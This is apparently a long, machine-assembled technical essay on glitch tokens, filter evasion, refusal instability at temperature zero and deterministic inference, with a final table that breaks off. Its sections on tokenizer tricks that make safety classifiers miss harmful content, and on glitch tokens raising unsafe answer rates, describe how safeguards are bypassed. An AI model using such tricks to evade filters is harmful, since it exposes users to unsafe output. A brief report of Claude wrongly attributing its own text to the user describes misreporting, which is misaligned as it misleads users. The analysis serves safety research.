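A filter that is itself a language model often has a different vocabulary from the model it guards. A string that is a single under-trained token in the guarded model may be split into several well-trained tokens in the filter. The filter can then process the request normally and block it, even if the guarded model would have mishandled it.

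The opposite mismatch, in which the filter misreads text that the guarded model interprets correctly, is the dangerous one. This could happen if the filter has glitch tokens of its own, but it can also happen without any. The Hacker News' *New TokenBreak Attack Bypasses AI Moderation with Single-Character Text Changes* (2025) describes an attack in which a slight change to the text led a protective classifier to miss harmful content because of how its tokenizer divided the altered words, leaving the model behind it exposed.

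A filter that checks the model's output may only have to classify ordinary text, because a glitch token in the request need not appear in the answer. The filter can then catch an unsafe answer even when the token has caused the refusal to fail, if its classifier recognises the content.

### What the older claim rests on

Researchers suggested that glitch tokens could help people evade safeguards before anyone tested the idea. In 2024, Land and Bartolo wrote that under-trained tokens "can potentially be exploited" to get around guardrails by pushing a model outside the range of its training. They did not test this themselves but cited a paper from earlier that year. Wu and colleagues later made a stronger claim in their background section, that glitch tokens can sometimes "bypass content filters", also citing earlier work.

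Land and Bartolo cite *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* (2024), in which Geiping, Shu and colleagues used an automated search to find inputs that would make chat models produce a chosen output. The targets included insults, false statements, hidden instructions and answers that never end, so only part of the work concerned refusals of harmful requests. Most of the data came from one model, the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2.

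Geiping and colleagues counted which tokens recurred in the inputs they had found. The frequent ones included a few glitch tokens, along with brackets, other punctuation and a piece of the marker that separates the user's text from the model's. They list five longer glitch tokens for Llama 2 and write that these "apparently induce behaviors that bypass intended model behavior".

The search could choose from more than 25,000 tokens in most runs, so the same odd strings are unlikely to have appeared repeatedly by chance. But counting them doesn't show what they contributed. That would have required removing them from the successful inputs, or replacing them with ordinary tokens, and measuring how often the inputs still worked. Glitch tokens were evidently not essential, because some successful inputs contained no Latin letters and so could not have included any of the five.

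None of these experiments involved a separate content filter. The original observation was that glitch tokens recur in inputs that make a chat model depart from its training. The claim that glitch tokens weaken filters may be true, but it doesn't follow from that observation.

### Glitch tokens in harmful requests

Tang and colleagues made a more direct test in *GlitchPatch*. They constructed 1,000 harmful requests for each of three models and put a glitch token into each, drawn at random from all those they had found in that model's vocabulary. The models answered with greedy decoding, and another model, GPT-5.6-Terra, judged whether each answer was unsafe. The researchers then repeated the test after replacing glitch tokens with sequences of normal tokens that spell the same string:

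| Model | Unsafe with glitch tokens | Unsafe after replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 30.9% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.1% | 4.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 17.3% | 4.1% |
| Average | 23.4% | 6.1% |

The 23.4% does not measure how much glitch tokens add, because some models answer a few harmful requests anyway and the safety appendix gives no rate for the same requests with nothing inserted. If the rate without an insertion were 3%, glitch tokens would have raised it by about 20 percentage points. If it were 10%, they would have raised it by about 13, and the replacement would have made the models safer than they were with nothing inserted.

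The comparison between the two columns is more informative, because the request contains exactly the same characters before and after the replacement and only the token numbers differ. A meaningless string in the middle of a request might confuse a model whether or not it is a glitch token, but if the string alone were responsible, the unsafe rate should have stayed about the same.

The 6.1% also includes some requests that still contained their original glitch token, because the method found no acceptable replacement for some tokens. For Qwen3.8-27B, it found replacements for 89.2% of the glitch tokens. If the remaining 10.8% of requests still drew unsafe answers at the original rate of 22.1%, they would account for about 2.4 of the 4.9 percentage points, and the rate for requests with a replaced token would be roughly 2.8%. This is an estimate, because tokens without a replacement may affect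 refusals more or less than the others.

*Adversarial Tokenization* found that dividing text into tokens in an unusual way can weaken refusals. Each replacement also divides a string in an unusual way, yet the unsafe rate fell. The replacements alter only a small part of each request, and Tang and colleagues chose them because the model handled them well in tests of repeating, spelling and counting. So any harm from the unusual division was evidently smaller than the benefit of avoiding the glitch token.

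Doing better on those tests does not necessarily make a model better at refusing. In the same comparison, a competing method that fixed 70.7% of glitch tokens left an unsafe rate of 15.6%, while another, designed with unsafe answers in mind, fixed only 58.4% but left a rate of 8.8%. Some tokens that a model can repeat correctly may therefore still interfere with its refusals.

The averages also combine severely under-trained tokens with mild cases, such as tokens whose characters the model miscounts. The most disruptive tokens could have a much larger effect than 23.4% suggests, and many of the others could have none.

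### What the judge counted as unsafe

Some of the difference may come from the scoring. Glitch tokens can make answers garbled or irrelevant, and a judge might label such an answer unsafe because it doesn't refuse, even though it gives no usable help. These answers are presumably more common before the replacement, so this error would exaggerate the improvement.

The models could write at most 64 tokens, usually a few dozen words, which makes it harder to tell harmful help from nonsense. An answer that agrees to help but would never have given real instructions can look much like one that would have. *Adversarial Tokenization* used a finer measure, StrongREJECT, which scores answers from 0 to 1 and gives high scores only to those that are compliant, relevant and accurate. Applying it to full-length answers would help to make the distinction.

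Tang and colleagues checked their judge on 100 randomly chosen outputs, and it agreed with two human annotators in 93% of cases. The 7% disagreement is larger than the 6.1% unsafe rate after replacement, so that rate is uncertain. But to create a difference of 17 percentage points, the judge would need to have wrongly labeled many more outputs unsafe before the replacement than after it. Separate agreement figures for each condition would show whether it did.

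The measured unsafe rate can vary considerably with the model used to judge responses. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) had two models label the same 35,005 responses to harmful requests as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Llama 3.1 70B labeled 5.6% of them as full compliance, and Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled 8.3%. The two models agreed on 89.1% of the labels, but mainly because most of the responses were clear refusals. Differences between rates measured by the same judge, such as the difference in *GlitchPatch*, are more reliable than the rates themselves.

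### A much higher figure

*One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), an earlier USENIX Security paper by some of the same researchers, reports a far larger effect. The language models they evaluated had an average unsafe rate of 96.36%, which fell to 2.87% after they edited the glitch tokens' embeddings.

The later test followed the earlier one's approach, yet its average was only 23.4%. Token selection could explain much of the gap. *GlitchPatch* drew its tokens at random from those it had detected, whereas the earlier paper aimed to show that glitch tokens can defeat safety mechanisms, and an attacker would use whichever tokens work best. Different models, requests and scoring rules could also contribute. Both figures can be right if 96.36% describes deliberate exploitation and 23.4% describes an arbitrary glitch token. The lower figure is the better guide to what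 happens when a glitch token appears by accident, although it too comes from requests that were already harmful.

Editing a token's embedding doesn't change the wording of the request, so the fall to 2.87% again suggests that most of the effect depends on how the model represents the token. The same editing method left an unsafe rate of 8.8% in the *GlitchPatch* test, another sign that the two tests differed in more than the choice of tokens.

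Tang and colleagues also report that the tokens' effects carry over between model families, tokenizers, commercial services and moderation systems. Because moderation systems are content filters, this is the most direct published claim that glitch tokens affect filters. However, the 96.36% average describes the language models' responses, not how often a filter let something through. The researchers informed nine providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

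The reported transfer between tokenizers is a little surprising, because if under-training is the cause, a string that is one bad token in the first model should become harmless in a model that splits it into familiar pieces. Some vocabularies do share bad tokens. Land and Bartolo confirmed that the same odd programming string was under-trained in models from the Qwen, StableLM and Llama families. But if the effect also appeared where the second tokenizer splits the string, something about the text itself would have to be responsible. The *GlitchPatch* results suggest that such an effect would usually be weaker.

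### Refusals that change at temperature zero

Even without a glitch token, a model can refuse a request once and comply when it receives the same request again. Both tests above depend on classifying responses as safe or unsafe, so the stability of that classification matters.

Most refusals appear to be far from a tie. *Safety Instincts* (2025) measured entropy in models' responses to harmful requests and found that it was low throughout refusals, but higher and more variable in unsafe responses. Entropy was lowest at words that acknowledged a danger and highest at words that signalled a willingness to help. Since a near tie requires some uncertainty, responses to borderline requests should be much more likely to change than clear refusals.

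In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) measured how often batching changes a refusal at temperature zero. The main experiment compared how three small models (1 to 3 billion parameters) responded to the same prompts under different batch conditions. The prompts were safety tests (harmful requests and questions designed to reveal bias) and ordinary questions about knowledge and reasoning.

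An automatic scorer's label changed in 0.51% of the safety comparisons and 0.14% of the ordinary ones. Kadadekar then read 63 of the apparent changes and judged only 17 to be real changes in behaviour. In most of the others, the model had refused both times in different words and the scorer had misclassified one of the refusals. Correcting for this lowered the estimated rate to about 0.16%. The correction depends on one person's judgement, but it shows that automatic scoring can easily exaggerate the problem.

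In a larger experiment with 15 models, again scored automatically, safety labels changed on 0% to 2.39% of safety prompts, depending on the model. They no longer changed more often than labels for ordinary questions. There were 159 changes from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance. Models whose text changed more under batching also tended to have more changes in refusals (a correlation of 0.91). The type of safety training made no detectable difference.

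Kadadekar also tested whether rounding was responsible. With vLLM's standard settings, the label changed again in 22 of 55 previously unstable cases. With its batch-invariant mode, no labels changed, and all 55 responses stayed the same word for word. Rounding therefore explains these unstable refusals as well as the varying biographies of Feynman, at least for three small models on one type of GPU.

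### Refusals over repeated runs

Larsen's study used somewhat larger models and repeated each request more often. It gave 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, five times at each of four temperatures. The table shows the percentage of requests for which at least one of the five responses received a different label (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance):

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
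|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

Only the temperature-zero row involves no deliberate sampling. The five runs used different seeds, but seeds don't affect greedy decoding, so any real differences in that row must have come from the calculation. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) cites Larsen for the statement that models "frequently alternate between refusal and compliance". That is too strong for temperature zero, where between 88% and 95% of requests kept the same label in all five runs and some of the changes were only between refusal and partial compliance.

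Some of the label changes at temperature zero also came from the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, rather than the model. Larsen found that even when all five responses to a request were identical, character for character, the judge gave mixed labels for 1 of 643 such requests to Llama 3.1 8B and 9 of 154 to Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge therefore caused at least 9 of the 81 label changes recorded for Qwen 2.5 7B at temperature zero. If it was equally inconsistent on the rest of that model's responses, it could account for about 50 of the 81.

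Judge error partly explains why Larsen's rates are so much higher than Kadadekar's 0.16%. Larsen also counted any change among five responses instead of comparing two, used three labels, and included many requests that were borderline for the models. With all temperatures combined, Llama 3.1 8B gave unstable responses to 89% of the requests involving copyright but to none of those about self-harm. It may not have clearly learned to treat the copyright requests as harmful.

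For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run gave the same label as the majority of five runs 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% of the time at temperature 1. One test at temperature zero is thus a fairly good guide to a model's usual decision, but a safe result doesn't guarantee that the next identical request will also be safe. Repeating the test under the same batch conditions may add little, because the model may repeat the same calculation. Kadadekar recommends testing refusals with the batch settings and software that the live service will use.

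Neither study deliberately included glitch tokens, so neither shows whether they make refusals less repeatable. Instability also doesn't plausibly explain the *GlitchPatch* results. Occasional changes in both directions would mostly cancel out over 1,000 requests, and they are far too rare to raise the unsafe rate from 6.1% to 23.4%.

### Filter verdicts near the threshold

A filter that uses fixed rules, such as a list of forbidden words, always gives the same verdict on the same text. When a language model is the filter, its verdict can vary for the same reasons as any other model's output. The model typically calculates the probability that a text is harmful, and the text is blocked if that probability exceeds a threshold. A typical bfloat16 rounding difference moves a probability near 50% by about two percentage points, so with a threshold of 50%, a text that scores 49% in one batch could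 score 51% in another and be blocked.

No study seems to have measured how often this happens in working filters. The closest substitute is Larsen's judge, which did much the same job as an output filter and gave different verdicts on identical text. However, it ran at the default temperature of 1, so sampling could explain the inconsistency. A filter at temperature zero should be more consistent.

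A glitch token could make a filter's verdict more or less repeatable. If it moved a text's score close to the threshold, the verdict might change from one request to the next. If it moved a harmful text's score far below the threshold, the filter would let the text through every time, so repeating the test would not reveal the mistake.

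## What has been seen in deployed systems?

People who get a strange reply from ChatGPT, Claude or another product often post it online, and some of them blame a glitch token. Most of these reports can't show whether glitch tokens make output less repeatable. To show that, a report has to identify the specific token, because many other faults also produce strange text. Someone also has to send exactly the same prompt more than once at temperature zero, because otherwise random sampling could explain a changed answer.

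### ChatGPT in early 2023

The reports about ChatGPT meet two of these conditions. Rumbelow and Watkins named specific tokens and regenerated the replies many times, but they could not set the temperature. ChatGPT presumably sampled its replies at random, yet it steadily answered "distribute" for " SolidGoldMagikarp", so this wrong word must have had nearly all the probability. If its probability had been 90%, twenty replies in a row would all have been "distribute" only about 12% of the time.

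On 14 February 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins noted that ChatGPT appeared to have been patched, but that very strange behaviour continued in the playground, OpenAI's web page for trying its GPT-3 models directly. OpenAI had apparently left those older models unchanged. The banana and robot answers came from one of them, at temperature zero.

### Tests of commercial models in 2024

Li and colleagues' tests meet all three conditions, because they included OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and GPT-4 and ran each test five times at temperature zero. But they report which tokens the models failed on, not how often the five answers differed. The raw answers could in principle show whether replies changed more often for glitch tokens than for the rest of the vocabulary.

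Land and Bartolo also tested suspicious tokens on commercial models. Companies usually keep these models' embeddings private, so outsiders can't rank the tokens. They can only pick likely candidates, for example from an open model with the same vocabulary, and test them with prompts. These tests can confirm that a model mishandles a token, but they don't show how close the top two logits were unless the company also returns probabilities.

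### Spam phrases in OpenAI's vocabulary

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, came with a new tokenizer of about 200,000 entries. Many of its Chinese tokens are whole phrases from gambling and adult websites. About 100 concern lotteries, including one that means "winning the lottery every day". A spam phrase in the vocabulary is a glitch token only if the model fails on it.

OpenAI uses the same tokenizer for GPT-5 and for gpt-oss, whose weights are public. This let Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, look for odd embeddings in gpt-oss and try the tokens on GPT-5. Land and Bartolo's method looks for short embeddings, but many of the spam phrases had unusually long ones, and Finke found no firm explanation for this. One reader objected that many factors affect an embedding's length, so length alone can't establish how much training a token received.

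Finke's prompts are better evidence. When Finke asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", it answered with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". The meanings are close, so GPT-5 had probably learned something about the Abkhaz word, but not enough to write it.

Finke then asked five OpenAI models to translate Chinese tokens and name their language, four times for each token. Of the 49 phrases in the published results, GPT-5 got 18 right every time, 19 wrong every time, and 12 right only some of the time. Claude 4, from Anthropic, always answered correctly, so the phrases are not hard to translate.

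Sampling alone could explain GPT-5's 12 mixed results, although they resemble the changing answers that much older models gave in 2023. Finke gives no temperature, and reasoning models such as GPT-5 generally don't offer the setting. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of a correct translation on each attempt, it would produce a mix of correct and incorrect translations in four attempts 87.5% of the time.

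Finke's examples from GPT-4o also don't show that output varied at temperature zero, though they are good examples of glitch tokens in a commercial model. When asked to spell "CHKERRQ", a function name from C programs, GPT-4o sometimes came close and sometimes made up something else. It spelled "CHANTABILITY", the end of "MERCHANTABILITY", as "Chanceability".

### What suppliers promise, and settings they have removed

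OpenAI and Microsoft promise only mostly repeatable output, even with a fixed seed. Google has described the output of its Gemini models at temperature zero as mostly deterministic, with a small amount of variation still possible. Anthropic's glossary says that lower temperatures give "more conservative and deterministic outputs", but it doesn't guarantee identical ones.

Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, goes further, stating in *Temperature* that a temperature of 0 "will always yield the same output". On a busy server, that would be true only if other requests had no effect on the calculation, so the sentence probably describes greedy decoding in theory. Cohere also says that repeating a request with the same seed produces the same tokens. In its example, a program asks twice for a random word with seed 45 and gets "onomatopoeia" both times. Cohere warns on the same page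 that model updates may invalidate a seed.

Users can no longer set temperature to zero on some newer models. The tutorial site Real Python reports that Anthropic's programming interface (API) now marks temperature as deprecated and, for models released after Claude Opus 4.6, rejects any value except 1.0. Researchers therefore cannot repeat the 2023 experiment on those models through Anthropic's API, because the output always involves sampling.

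Programmers don't always get an error message when a model doesn't support temperature. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, warns in its guide to Claude Sonnet 5 that the model no longer supports the setting and that requests containing it will succeed with the value "silently ignored". A tester could ask for temperature zero, receive varying answers and wrongly conclude that greedy decoding had failed. OpenRouter describes the remaining control on Claude Opus 4.7 as an "effort" setting, which influences how much work the model puts into a response but doesn't turn off sampling.

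A programming error can also make output vary when the temperature is set to zero. Agno's *Honor temperature=0 on Claude for deterministic output* (2026) describes a bug in the company's software for connecting programs to language models. The code checked whether the programmer had set a temperature by testing whether the value counted as "true". Python treats the number 0.0 as "false", so the software treated a temperature of zero as missing, and Claude ran at its default temperature, which is near 1.0.

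In the Jack and Jane example, two independent requests at temperature 1 would choose different words about 49% of the time, whereas at temperature zero both would choose "girl" unless a numerical error overcame its large lead. Any user's report of nondeterminism at temperature zero therefore needs evidence that the server applied the setting.

### An ordinary phrase that misleads Claude

Tang and colleagues write in *GlitchPatch* that glitch tokens persist in GPT-5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6, and they cite one report for each model. Finke's post supports the claim about GPT-5. The report about Claude describes a different problem, and the one about GPT-6 is a complaint about repetition.

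*Opus 5 Glitch Text* (Hruss, 2026) describes Claude's responses to a short, ordinary English phrase that leaves a request incomplete. Claude often wrote a long text of its own, such as an imagined conversation between a user and an assistant, instead of asking what the user meant. When the user asked where the text had come from, Claude consistently said it came from the user's prompt. Hruss first suspected that Claude was revealing other people's prompts, but came to think that it was continuing the unfinished request as if it were still the user's turn.

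As one reader suggested, this would be a confusion about who is speaking. That doesn't require an under-trained token, and nobody in the discussion identified one. Claude also seems to have understood the words, because when users changed the phrase to mention a story or a mathematical proof, it wrote a story or a proof. A model that misread the phrase as badly as text-davinci-003 misread "TheNitrome" would be unlikely to do that.

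Readers who tried to reproduce the effect reported very different success rates. One saw it in about 70% of attempts. Another saw it almost every time through OpenRouter, with reasoning turned off. A third failed in more than 30 attempts on Claude's website but succeeded through Anthropic's API. One reader compared several accounts and suspected that Anthropic's servers handled some of them differently, while another thought the company had patched the website.

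None of this is evidence of nondeterminism at temperature zero. The API requires a temperature of 1.0 for models newer than Opus 4.6, including Opus 5, and sampling could easily make the effect appear in some runs and not others. The readers also used different wordings, reasoning settings and system prompts (instructions that a product adds before the user's text), so their success rates don't measure how one prompt behaves under constant conditions.

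### Endless repetition

For GPT-6, Tang and colleagues cite a bug report on OpenAI's developer forum titled "ChatGPT 6 (High) infinite token repetition loop". The title describes the model's output but doesn't give a cause, a vocabulary entry or a temperature. The repeated token may be one that the model normally handles without difficulty.

Similar loops occur with very common words. In *"are" you chewing my tokens?* (2026), a user of the programming tool Cursor reports that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote "are" about a thousand times during a long reasoning session. The user didn't know how to reproduce the loop, and a reply on the forum called it a known issue. Too little training on the token can't explain this failure, because "are" is one of the most common words in English.

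In *Infinite loop bug while using the Gemini 3*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user describes Gemini 3 Flash repeating "end." until it ran out of tokens. The user blamed a constraint that forced the output into a fixed data format. Such a constraint can exclude the token with the highest logit and force the model to continue from one it would not otherwise have chosen, which the user believed started the loop. The diagnosis comes from one person's software, but it is plausible and doesn't involve a glitch token.

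A model can also repeat its reply just once. Users in *Regression*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, report that GPT-5.5 sometimes wrote its whole reply twice. One of them, who used the API directly, was billed for the tokens in both copies, so the model had generated the second copy and the fault was not just in how an app displayed the text. Again, nobody linked the problem to a particular vocabulary entry.

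### Faults in the serving software

Some strange output comes from errors in the software that chooses tokens, even when the model's scores are correct. On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began to produce nonsensical text. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) attributes this to an update that introduced a bug in the step where the model chooses token numbers, with kernels returning incorrect results on certain GPU configurations. This was more serious than the rounding differences described earlier, which only slightly change a correct result.

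Anthropic published a much more detailed account the following year. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made Claude's responses worse in August and early September 2025:

| Fault | Began | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Degraded responses from Sonnet 4, with 16% of its requests affected in the worst hour |
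| Wrong settings on servers with Google's TPU chips | 25 August | Unlikely tokens sometimes received high probabilities, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers |
| Error in the compiler for the TPU chips | 25–26 August | The software sometimes missed the most likely token |

The wrong settings caused errors that users could easily have blamed on a glitch token. A user who asked a question in English might see a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and a programmer might get code with an obvious syntax error. These errors could occur with ordinary prompts, and they stopped when Anthropic reversed the change.

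The compiler error grew out of an older problem specific to temperature zero. In December 2024, Anthropic discovered that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token. The model calculated probabilities in bfloat16, but the compiler converted some operations to float32 to make them faster. Two operations that should have found the same highest probability could therefore get different results.

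As a simplified example, suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.5990, which rounds to about 0.5977 in bfloat16. If one operation finds the maximum in float32 and gets 0.5990, and a second looks for that number among the bfloat16 values, the second finds no match. The software may then discard the most likely token and choose a less likely one.

Unlike an ordinary rounding difference, this fault could remove a token with a large lead and so produce a much stranger answer. Nondeterminism at temperature zero therefore doesn't necessarily mean the logits were close. Rumbelow and Watkins inferred a near tie from the changing answers they saw in 2023, but a selection fault on OpenAI's servers could also have produced them. There is no evidence that OpenAI had such a fault at the time.

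Anthropic worked around the problem in December 2024. On 26 August 2025 it rewrote the code to remove what it believed was the cause, and it removed the workaround. The workaround had been hiding a separate compiler error that affected approximate top-k, an operation that quickly finds the most likely tokens. The approximation should make mistakes only among the least likely tokens, but it sometimes returned completely wrong results.

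The error appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. It could also depend on which operations ran before or after it and on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the error in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in some requests to two other models. It then switched to an exact version of the operation and moved some calculations to float32.

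Users could not have worked this out from the answers. The three faults overlapped and affected different models and platforms at different rates, so the complaints seemed contradictory. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

The postmortem also qualifies an assurance Anthropic gave when people complained that Claude 3 had become worse after its launch. In a statement quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Anthropic's Jason Clinton said that tens of thousands of identical servers loaded the same unchanging model file and ran the same software. By 2025, Anthropic was serving Claude on three kinds of hardware, each with its own optimisations. An unchanged model file doesn't guarantee unchanged output if the software around it differs or contains errors.

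Unusual tokens can also cause faults in the software that runs language models. Ding, Xu and colleagues reported in *Token Injection*, presented at the 2025 Black Hat Europe security conference, that reserved control tokens in a user's text could crash some of these programs. These are not glitch tokens, because developers gave them a purpose and the failure occurs in the software rather than in the model.

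### The cases compared

The table applies the three conditions to each case. "Not stated" means that the report leaves the condition open.

| Case | Specific vocabulary entry identified? | Temperature zero used? | Same prompt repeated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, early 2023 | Yes | No, setting unavailable | Yes, often with the same wrong answer |
| GPT-3 playground, early 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes, and some answers changed |
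| Li and colleagues' tests of OpenAI models, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes, five times, without a measured rate of change |
| Land and Bartolo's tests of commercial models, 2024 | Yes | Not established | Not established |
| Chinese spam phrases in GPT-5, 2025 | Yes | Not stated | Yes, four times, with some mixed results |
| Incomplete request to Claude Opus 5, 2026 | No | No, API requires 1.0 | Yes, but under varying conditions |
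| GPT-6 repetition complaint, 2026 | None in the title | Not stated | Not stated |
| "are" loop in Claude Opus 4.6, 2026 | No | Not stated | No |
| "end." loop in Gemini 3 Flash | No | Not stated | Not stated |
| Doubled replies from GPT-5.5 | No | Not stated | Yes, in one user's comparison |
| ChatGPT's nonsense, February 2024 | No | No, sampling | Not stated |
| Claude's dropped token, December 2024 | No | Yes | Not stated |
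| Claude's compiler error, 2025 | No | Not stated | Yes, and results changed |

Two of these cases meet all three conditions, but only the GPT-3 playground case includes a report that the answers changed, and that report has no exact counts. No public case includes a comparison with ordinary prompts, which would show whether the glitch token caused the changes.

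## What can be repaired, and what does each repair leave in place?

Engineers can repair the server or the token, but each repair leaves the other problem in place. If OpenAI's servers had been fully deterministic in 2023, a request to repeat " guiActiveUn" would have produced the same wrong answer every time, either the banana or the robot. Repairing the token might have produced the right answer, but the server would still have rounded its sums differently from batch to batch, so other answers could still have changed between runs.

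Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, make the same distinction in their formal definition of determinism. A server is deterministic if, for a fixed model and configuration, two requests with the same prompt and the same random starting state always get identical logits, to the last bit. They point out that a server can meet this definition and still produce incorrect logits.

### Adding in the same order every time

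Thinking Machines makes a server's output repeatable by fixing the order of addition for each request, whatever else is in the batch. This requires changing RMSNorm, matrix multiplication and attention, the three operations that add up long lists of numbers. Operations that treat every number separately need no change.

RMSNorm rescales a hidden vector to a standard size by dividing each entry by the square root of the average of the squared entries. For the vector (3, 4), the average of the squares is 12.5 and its square root is about 3.54, so the rescaled vector is about (0.85, 1.13). A real vector has thousands of entries, so the order in which the kernel adds the squares affects the rounding. The batch-invariant kernel gives each vector to one core, which computes the whole sum. This leaves some cores idle when the batch is small, but Thinking Machines considers this tolerable because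 small batches finish quickly anyway.

For matrix multiplication, the company compiles one kernel configuration and uses it for every batch size. This is about 20% slower than cuBLAS, NVIDIA's standard library. The slowdown is greatest for very small batches, because the configuration uses an instruction designed for larger ones.

Attention needs two changes. In the first, the server stores the results for new text in the cache before the kernel runs, so that the kernel always works on one continuous text. In the earlier example, 80 cached tokens and 48 new ones then fill four blocks of 32, just as 128 new tokens would.

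The other change is to how a kernel divides long texts between cores. A standard kernel uses as many equal pieces as it needs to keep the cores busy, so it might divide 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250, or into two pieces of 500 on a busier server. The batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of the pieces instead of the number. With a size of 256, it always divides 1,000 tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

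With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Richard Feynman were identical. To measure the slowdown, Thinking Machines had Qwen3-8B write 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each on one GPU. Standard vLLM took 26 seconds and the first deterministic version took 55. A better attention kernel reduced this to 42 seconds, still 62% longer than standard vLLM.

### What vLLM and SGLang offer now

The two main open programs for serving models, SGLang and vLLM, now have deterministic modes, which are off by default. SGLang added its mode in September 2025, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives an average slowdown of 34.35%. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, vLLM's mode runs on fairly recent NVIDIA GPUs and some AMD and Intel hardware.

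Under some loads, the slowdown from deterministic inference can be much worse than the average. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran two models on four H100 GPUs under various loads. SGLang's deterministic mode took 1.59 to 6.34 times as long per output token as its standard settings, and vLLM's took 2.83 to 10.3 times as long. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request for deterministic output also slows the other requests in its batch, because the whole batch has to use the slower kernels. This cut throughput by 56% in its test.

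The modes also don't work equally well for every model. Qin and colleagues compared logits bit by bit under four kinds of variation. They changed the batch, processed the prompt in pieces of different sizes, compared an answer as the model wrote it with the same answer supplied as a prompt, and reused cached text. The table gives the number of matching comparisons when the programs used FlashAttention 3:

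| Mode | Model | Batch changed | Prompt in pieces | Written or supplied | Cache reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, standard | Llama 3.1 8B | 177 of 296 | 49 of 90 | 53 of 384 | 3 of 14 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | Llama 3.1 8B | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |
| SGLang, deterministic | Llama 3.1 8B | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | Gemma 3 4B | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |
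| SGLang, deterministic | Gemma 3 4B | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 10 of 14 |

Both modes were perfect on Llama 3.1 8B and failed in every category on Gemma 3 4B. Even on Llama, only 3 of the 384 comparisons between written and supplied answers matched when SGLang used a different attention program, Triton. A mismatch in the last bit of a logit rarely changes the chosen token, and Qin and colleagues don't treat every mismatch as a bug. But anyone who needs identical text has to test the model and settings they use.

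Several research systems try to reduce the slowdown. Xin and colleagues observe that many fast kernels are individually batch-invariant, but results change because the server chooses between kernels based on batch size. Detent therefore keeps the fast kernels and fixes only the few values that determine the choice. For one attention kernel on Llama-3.1-70B, it had to fix only three of the 8,076 values in the graph. With settings tuned for each load, Detent took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard settings.

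*CoRun* (2026) uses padding to control the shape of each calculation, and reports 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant inference. Qin and colleagues' Vosti uses fixed kernels and comes with a machine-checked proof that scheduling and caching cannot change the logits. Its results matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, but it is slower than SGLang's deterministic mode. Both systems were tested by the people who built them, so independent measurements could be less favourable.

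### More digits, or a second look at close calls

When a model runs in float32, the order of addition can still vary, but the resulting differences are much smaller. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty say this takes about twice the memory and computation. Yuan and colleagues designed a less demanding version called LayerCast, which stores the weights in a 16-bit format and converts them to float32 for each calculation. Their float32 tests showed that greater precision makes changed answers rarer but doesn't rule them out.

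Another approach is to generate text with the fast kernels and check it afterwards. LLM-42 recalculates every token with a fixed order of addition. MarginGate, a 2026 system by Chu, Zhou and Zhang, rechecks a token only if the logit gap is below a threshold.

Suppose batching never changes the top token's lead by more than 0.5 and the threshold is 0.75. If the lead is 6, batching can't reverse it, so the server accepts the token immediately. If the lead is 0.1, the server recalculates the step in the fixed order and takes the top token. The recalculation always gives the same result, so every run continues with the same token. A lead close to the threshold might trigger a check in one run but not in another, but both runs still choose the same token because the lead is too large for batching to reverse.

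According to Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, MarginGate made Llama-3.1-8B's answers identical while rechecking 18.56% of steps. In their own data from a much smaller model, a threshold of 0.75 would have been enough, and 8% of steps fell below it. The threshold depends on the largest change seen in testing, so a rare larger change could still escape rechecking. If glitch tokens do produce more near ties, such a system would have to recheck answers involving them more often, which would make those answers slower rather than inconsistent.

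### Training the model to decide more clearly

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to reduce the number of near ties by changing the model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on school mathematics problems and added a penalty to the usual training loss:

penalty = max(0, m − g)

Here g is the gap between the model's two highest logits and m is the margin they want. With a margin of 1.5, a gap of 0.5 adds a penalty of 1.0, and a gap of 6 adds nothing. They measured the changes caused by batching and found a value that 99.9% of them did not exceed. They set m to twice that value, reasoning that the highest logit could fall by the measured value while its rival rose by the same amount.

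The next table compares three margins with ordinary fine-tuning. They counted flips in the answers to 256 problems and measured accuracy on 1,319:

| Margin | Token flips | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 197 | 35.9% |
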